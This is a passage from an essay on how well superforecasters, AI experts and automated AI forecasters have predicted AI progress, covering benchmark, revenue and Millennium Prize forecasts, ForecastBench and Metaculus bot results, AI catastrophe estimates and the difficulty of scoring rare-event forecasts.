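|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model that its developers happened to publish on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

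Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without this limitation, which predicted the MATH score for 2026. AI reached 50.3% in 2022, around the 75th percentile of that forecast. A team with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI had therefore seen only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than that by 2026.

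AI researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the Hypermind forecasters expected, and at least one person had told the research group that MATH was pointless because it was far too hard for AI. But these were informal opinions, and the experts who gave numerical forecasts the following year did better.

To forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, Steinhardt listed the technical changes that might raise each score, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each change would add. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the resulting forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's range covered the MATH result but was again far too low on MMLU. At one point its median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already score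 74.2%.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked the forecasts of these two benchmarks. He placed his own and Metaculus's roughly level at the top, followed by those of the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. The XPT forecasts were for 2024, so he had to judge them against Metaculus's predictions for that year, but the institute's later scoring also put the experts ahead of the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

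The superforecasters went wrong partly because they had trouble keeping up with the news. In the first stage of the XPT, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, even though Minerva reached 50% around the time those forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress. AI companies also know some results long before outsiders do. One person who entered both contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

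Forecasters were also out of date in the study of AI and biological risk that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025. The study's experts and generalists thought AI was still years away from matching a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, but a model had already done so. Misjudging AI's current abilities is a different mistake from misjudging how fast they will change, and better background material could have corrected it.

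### LEAP forecasts that can already be checked

LEAP has asked about several quantities that outside organisations measure. These are median forecasts from its surveys in 2025 and 2026:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Close to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| The same, end of 2027 | 55% | Close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
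| The same, end of 2030 | 75% | Close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best score was 19% when the panel first saw the question. The typical expert in Murphy and colleagues' report gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3% by the end of 2025, so the actual 40.7% was high but not very surprising. The forecast for the end of 2030 was further off. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93%, a level AI passed more than four years early.

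Some of the panel's written reasons have held up better than others. Pessimists argued that the fastest progress was over, that there was too little good mathematical training data, or that language models could only copy patterns. Optimists pointed out that computers can check many mathematical answers, which makes training easier, and that scores on earlier tests had jumped within three years.

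In a separate survey by AI Digest, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents were also fairly close on most other tests, but they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Epoch thought this was because they had not extended existing trends and had expected AI companies to be more reluctant to report high scores.

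LEAP's experts made a larger mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast was that AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The jump in the score therefore exaggerates how much AI improved, though the forecast was still off by five years.

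In the survey of April and May 2026, participants forecast AI "time horizons", the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long a skilled person would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for December. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median dates for experts and the public were 2030 and 2037. Getting from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so even the superforecasters' date looks late.

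The forecasts missed on company revenue as well as on tests. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who also forecasts for LEAP, reviewed the panel's record and other predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the total at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The superforecasters had expected revenue to triple in a year, and it more than tripled in about seven months. Axios (2026) gave a total of about $120 billion in late July. The companies count revenue differently, so the exact total is uncertain, but both figures are well above the forecast.

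Use of AI at work also grew somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Most had predicted that people would use generative AI in about 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. This is true of superforecasters in the XPT, but the LEAP questions in the table give little support for it. Superforecasters did about as well as experts on mathematics and very slightly better on task length.

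### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and similar answers from superforecasters and the public.

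Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Formally validating the solution could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Even so, the forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly score well. LEAP's resolution criteria require the Clay institute to accept the solution, and the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would therefore have needed a solution published by the end of 2025. A "yes" by the end of 2030 needs one published by the end of 2028, and it could take longer than two years for the institute to accept it, since the one earlier prize took about seven years from publication.

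The experts' 10% for 2027 was too high under the rules, even though OpenAI published its solution more than a year before the deadline. The score won't measure how well forecasters understood the technology, because someone who expected an AI proof in 2026 and read the rules would have answered close to zero, as would someone who thought AI could never do original mathematics.

The forecasters' written reasons help to separate the well-reasoned low forecasts from the others. Some forecasters gave low numbers because of the two-year rule, which was good forecasting. Others argued that current AI couldn't do creative mathematics at all, or that the problems would need entirely new kinds of AI, and they were wrong however the question resolves.

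Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP study, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030, about twice the superforecasters' median of 20.5%. The biggest influence on his forecast was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published the solution, within about two months of the date Hassabis had suggested.

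Professional knowledge of AI did little to prevent this miss. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Leaders of AI companies have often predicted that progress would come sooner than it did. Anthropic's chief executive forecast that AI would do 90% of American coding within six months, which one LEAP expert called "a fantastic dud". Todd thinks people would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever these leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months.

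The scenario *AI 2027* was also too fast overall, as events have moved at about 70–90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast that the leading companies' combined rate would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

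Cautious forecasts have been most accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds none. This is little evidence of skill specific to superforecasters, because people who expected AGI soon mostly agreed. Todd, for example, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

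The forecasts that could distinguish between the groups haven't resolved yet. LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Karger and colleagues' forecasts of growth and employment run to 2050, so events in 2026 can't settle them.

The forecasts about self-driving cars can be checked sooner. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, the public 5% and superforecasters 2%. Mayland's reasoning was probably typical of the lower forecasts. He started from 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed that the share would double every year, which gives about 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He expected city-by-city regulation and the need to build cars to slow adoption even if the technology improved quickly. If the 2027 figure is close to 2%, superforecasters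 will have a good case that they understand how technology spreads better than AI experts do, regardless of how well they forecast test scores.

### What repeated misses in one direction can show

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four XPT questions gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. This treats each miss as separate evidence against a forecaster, which may be a mistake. On this calculation, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1, so someone who started out trusting both views equally would now be more than 98% confident in the experts'.

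But the four outcomes had much the same cause. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores together. If the four results count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only about two to four, and the same person should be roughly 68% to 79% confident. The truth is probably somewhere between this and treating the results as independent, since an Olympiad gold medal doesn't follow automatically from good scores on multiple-choice exams.

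Early results also overstate how often forecasters underestimate AI progress. A forecast that AI will score 75% in 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, if AI has already passed that score, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. This bias doesn't affect forecasts for dates that have already passed, such as Hypermind's for June 2022 or LEAP's for the end of 2025, and most of those were also too low.

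The record is more worrying because the misses came from different groups in 2022, 2025 and 2026, after earlier misses were public. This suggests a problem with common forecasting habits, not just one unlucky panel. Todd names two such habits from personal experience. One is assuming that the faster progress seen since 2024 will partly fall back to its older, slower rate. The other is thinking about test scores in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will keep underestimating a score until it's already high.

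People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizons that seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

A client could reasonably raise a superforecaster team's estimate of next year's test scores. The same correction is much less justified for a forecast of unemployment, where their caution hasn't yet caused any obvious mistakes. The correction may also go out of date, because superforecasters no longer seem slower than experts on questions about AI's abilities. They expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner, and Good Judgment recounts that they were also the group most optimistic about automated forecasting, with a median forecast that AI would beat superforecasters' own benchmark by 2028.

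## Automated forecasters compared with hired teams

Superforecasters' median forecast that AI would beat their own benchmark by 2028 may also prove too cautious. By July 2026, about five months after that survey came out, several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A client can now get a probability from software that costs a dollar or two to run. But the tests behind this result cover short-range questions, and many commissioned forecasts about AI concern the distant future.

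### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a large language model with access to current information and a set of instructions. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests for such "bots", has published the instructions for its own simple versions. The bot first collects recent news about the question. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

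Better systems add more steps. Cassi AI's system, which led the other AI systems on the institute's benchmark in July, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Many bot makers then correct the number using past results. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the odds *o* to new odds *o′* with the formula ln *o′* = *a* + *b* ln *o*, using the constants *a* and *b* that would have worked best on questions with known answers. When *a* is 0 and *b* is above 1, this is the same as extremising. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research on bots, reports that Platt scaling lowered the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

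The same review puts the running costs of the best bots in an autumn 2025 contest at about $1.40 per question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for one forecast, which would cover a bot's running costs for almost 1,800 questions. That comparison leaves out the work of building the bot, which took the makers of top-ten entries from under 40 hours to more than four months.

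The difference in speed is just as large. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Its system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, so software can gain accuracy by doing the full analysis.

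### Results against people

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. Software generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and cover a wider range of events. Superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while AI systems keep answering new ones, so the institute adjusts scores for how hard the questions were.

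Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By extending the trend in a straight line, they estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The July 2026 result came a few months before that central date. The institute tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a superforecaster lead at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results don't prove equality, because a small human advantage could easily produce them too. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median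 on market questions, which no named system had done before.

The Metaculus Cup is a public contest in which people and bots answer the same questions about world events. Preseen came third in spring 2026. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. AI systems went on to take the top two places, and no AI had won the cup before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

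de Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. Part of the reason may be that most people don't answer everything. In the spring Cup, only 54 of the 1,130 human entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. A bot can answer them all and never gets bored, so its ranking may partly reflect stamina.

Metaculus's contests between ten of its Pro Forecasters and the ten best bots are better controlled. Metaculus writes the questions, which range from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to elections and space. They include numerical and multiple-choice questions as well as yes-or-no ones, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. It combines each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score in each contest, where zero would be a tie:

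| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of one percent less. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

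Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer contest, down from nine in the spring. A client also can't assume that any given bot will be good enough, since the combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### Matching the benchmark and beating it

The other LEAP groups expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench later than 2028, with medians of 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI matching superforecasters in 2026 doesn't settle which group was right, because the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall in the institute's July table. A person could have expected AI to match superforecasters in 2026 but not clearly beat them until 2028. One superforecaster on the panel predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI", because it requires excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

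But AI might also move ahead on the leaderboard by luck. Good Judgment quotes another respondent, who pointed out that the institute tests several systems every two weeks. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of scoring better by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would beat the superforecasters would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real chance would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions and tend to get lucky on the same ones. Even so, a lead that lasted several months would be much better evidence of skill than one narrow first place.

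### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but some of its criticisms are sound. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating. ForecastBench collected about eight forecasts per question, whereas Good Judgment assigns at least 16 people to even a basic client job, according to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 scores age, and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

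Metaculus's contests largely avoid the problem of old scores, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited those contests in July as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". That was true in the first half of 2025, but by spring 2026 the margin had shrunk to 1.25 points.

Good Judgment also argues that ForecastBench has too many questions that suit machines. Dataset questions reward looking up figures, and so do some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In April 2026 superforecasters still had a large lead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI, but that lead had disappeared by July.

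The spring Metaculus contest offers some support for the idea that people still forecast better than bots on non-numerical questions. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

A more serious objection is that an AI system could score well on market questions by copying the market price. In one test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had seen. As of August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had done better once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

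This objection weakens the evidence for both people and machines. On these questions, a client could have done about as well by looking up the market price for free. Most commissioned questions have no market price, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how well either would forecast without one.

The objection about teamwork and updating remains largely untested. Metaculus combines its professionals' separate forecasts into a "team" forecast and scores each forecast at one moment, so later updates don't count. A team that discusses a question for two weeks might do better, although Hauenstein's reanalysis casts doubt on how much discussion helps. Updating could easily favour the software, since rerunning it daily costs little.

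Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 interest-rate decision as an example of human judgment. Its superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so this one case is very weak evidence that they forecast better.

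Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. To measure how well AI can predict the effects of a decision, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

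People may also still be better at writing the questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems drafted questions that had ambiguous resolution criteria or relied on data that didn't exist.

Replacing human forecasters with software wouldn't fix the tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander recalls that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution.

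### Asking the models about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe and updates them weekly, in September 2026. The institute uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and gives probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The published forecast is the median of the four.

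The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results alongside LEAP experts' answers to a similar question from the spring:

| AI catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's estimate for 2050 is three times the experts', but the four models' estimates varied widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100, AIRO's estimate was 19% and the experts' was 10%. Dividing the medians suggests that AI accounts for roughly two thirds of the total risk in the models' forecasts and half in the experts'.

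AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The institute describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones, and says its forecasts of how policies would change the risk are preliminary. It says the ForecastBench results give "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be state of the art. It also warns that AIRO's separate forecasts of smaller disasters are not forecasts of deaths alone, since $220 billion of damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

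There is good reason to doubt that the models' answers are independent of human ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

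Agreement this close could come from shared training data. The explanations in 18% of the models' answers mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models in that study had no web access, but AIRO's models have it, so they can also look up the latest human forecasts, perhaps including LEAP's. If they rely on those forecasts, AIRO's figures add little evidence beyond the surveys.

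More expensive models tended to give higher estimates in Kauk's study, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or because their developers trained them differently. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What short-range accuracy leaves open

ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines up to ten years away, but most of those that have resolved had the shortest deadlines. The track record of automated forecasters, like that of superforecasters, therefore comes mostly from short-range questions, and some of the methods behind it can't be used to forecast AI catastrophes decades away. A bot can look up recent news about an election or copy a market price, but no such news or price exists for a catastrophe in 2080. Platt scaling needs a large set of resolved questions,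 and no questions about AI catastrophes have resolved.

Some habits that help bots in contests would make their forecasts of rare catastrophes worse. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus contest, 38% of winning bots limited how high or low their probabilities could go, and among the winners this was associated with higher scores. On ordinary questions, a lower limit of 1% barely lowers a bot's score and prevents disastrous mistakes. But AIRO's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, and a bot with that limit would have to report a probability at least 100 times as high.

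Researchers could in principle test machines over long periods in a way they can't test people. A model trained only on text from before 1990 could forecast the following 30 years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. Telling a current model to ignore later information doesn't work, according to a study that *AI forecasting in 2026* cites, so researchers would have to train a new one without it. The new model would have far less text to learn from than the models in AIRO, so its score might not be a good guide to theirs. The test also couldn't include an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

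## Should generalists be trusted on events without precedent?

Most people who use forecasts of AI catastrophe can't assess all the arguments behind them, so they have to decide whose to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%, but neither group has a record of forecasting extinctions.

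The case for siding with the superforecasters is therefore indirect. They forecast ordinary events unusually well, which suggests a general skill. If that skill extends to AI, to events decades away and to probabilities below 1%, their 0.4% deserves more weight than the experts' 3%. Supporters add that many AI risk specialists were worried about it before they became experts. Some parts of this argument have much better evidence than others.

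### Skill and expertise

Superforecasters clearly beat the general public, but few studies have compared them fairly with experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters were about 3% more accurate. The study covered 217 questions about infectious disease, and experts with forecasting experience did best, Leech and Yagudin write in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023). All the experts had chosen to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

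Leech and Yagudin suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability. Even an advantage of that size is a weak reason to ignore AI experts on extinction, where the two groups' median forecasts differ by a factor of eight. Some of the older evidence is also easy to misread, because the "dilettantes" who matched the experts in Tetlock's 2005 research were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own field.

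Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include Superforecasters. That's a fair point, but it means there is even less evidence that Superforecasters beat experts. Hatch would rather combine the two groups than choose between them, which fits the result of the disease study.

Experts may have a bigger advantage on AI than on most subjects. Leech and Yagudin were 40% confident that expertise helps in complex fields such as machine learning, because predicting what larger models will do requires some understanding of how they work. Superforecasters' predictions of AI test results in 2022 were further off than experts', which fits this idea, but the two groups have made similar mistakes since.

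Whether AI kills everyone depends partly on how governments, armies and companies react to early accidents. People who train language models have no special knowledge of that, while superforecasters have spent years predicting how institutions behave. It would be reasonable to trust AI experts more about what AI will be able to do, and superforecasters more about how people will respond.

### Forecasts decades ahead

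In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past forecasts about how well people predict events ten or more years ahead. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no explanation of what would count as one. Old forecasts also rarely included probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had been overconfident. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its results were hard to interpret for some of the same reasons.

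He did find one encouraging result for superforecasters, in an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50%. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as good at 375 days as at 125. Perhaps their accuracy would also fall slowly over longer periods. But going from one year to 75 is a huge extrapolation, and this measure doesn't help with a question on which both groups are far below 50%.

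The best direct evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, compared specialists with well-educated generalists at 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the other asked which borders would change. These are the average Brier scores across all three periods:

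| Subject | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, but the small difference on borders wasn't statistically significant. On borders, both groups beat a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. So people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and expertise helps with some subjects and not others.

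These results are hard to apply to AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI changes quickly. The samples were also small, with 4 nuclear specialists among 13 people in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. The generalists weren't superforecasters, who might have done better. Participants could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who believed 0.4% and someone who believed 3% would both have answered zero.

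### Very small probabilities

Telling a 0.4% forecaster from a 3% forecaster takes a lot of questions. Suppose there are many unrelated rare events, and one person gives each of them 0.4% while another gives each of them 3%. A judge counts how many happen and decides who was right:

| Number of questions | Judge picks 3% if at least this many happen | Chance of error if 0.4% is right | Chance of error if 3% is right |
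|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 100 | 2 | 6% | 19% |
| 210 | 3 | 5% | 5% |

About 200 questions would therefore be enough for a fairly reliable result. Researchers could run such a test on ordinary rare events with deadlines a year away, but it would only show who is better at forecasting those events. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a single question. If it hasn't happened by 2100, that will favour the 0.4% forecast over the 3% forecast by about 1.03 to 1 (0.996 to 0.97).

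The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. One is perfect, and the other is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, on a random mix of likely and unlikely events, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the perfect one had the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

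Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their luck on ordinary events would cancel out. Tens of thousands of questions would then be enough, and only several hundred of them would need to be about events with a probability below 1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing track records contain too few rare events to reveal the problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that there is very little research on whether people can forecast such events accurately.

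A record from a period without disasters also favors whoever gave the lowest probabilities of disaster. In 1997, the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the generalists gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists got better Brier scores on their 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists a better 0.73. Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk will likewise look good as long as no AI disaster happens.

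Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for questions about catastrophes. This score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. If the catastrophe happened, a 0.4% forecast would score 5.5 and a 3% forecast would score 3.5, whereas their Brier scores would be almost the same (0.99 and 0.94).

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to report a number from the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5.9% should report 3%, because that is the right probability to act on and gives the best expected logarithmic score.

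### Who chooses to study AI risk

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, and then to spend their time with colleagues who agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason to expect experts' estimates to be too high. It helps explain why the experts are worried, but people also choose a subject because they have looked at the evidence and found it alarming.

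Tetlock's study is a rare test of whether specialists exaggerate the dangers they study. The researchers had expected nuclear specialists to overstate the risk of proliferation because doing so makes their field look important. Specialists did overestimate the risk, but by less than generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This is a good reason not to discount experts automatically, though nuclear specialists could learn from real weapons programmes, while AI risk experts have no past AI takeover to study.

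Karger said that three superforecasters turned down the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. Those who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks, but Karger thought this mattered less, since the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

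Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasting community leans toward worry because so many of its members are involved in effective altruism. That concern is reasonable for Samotsvety but much less convincing for the tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had ties to the movement.

### The 2022 dispute over nuclear risk

Generalists and a specialist had a similar disagreement about nuclear war just after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 Samotsvety (2022) published a forecast by eight people, some from outside the group, of the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The nuclear weapons specialist Peter Scoblic then went through the forecast step by step and gave his own estimates:

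| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
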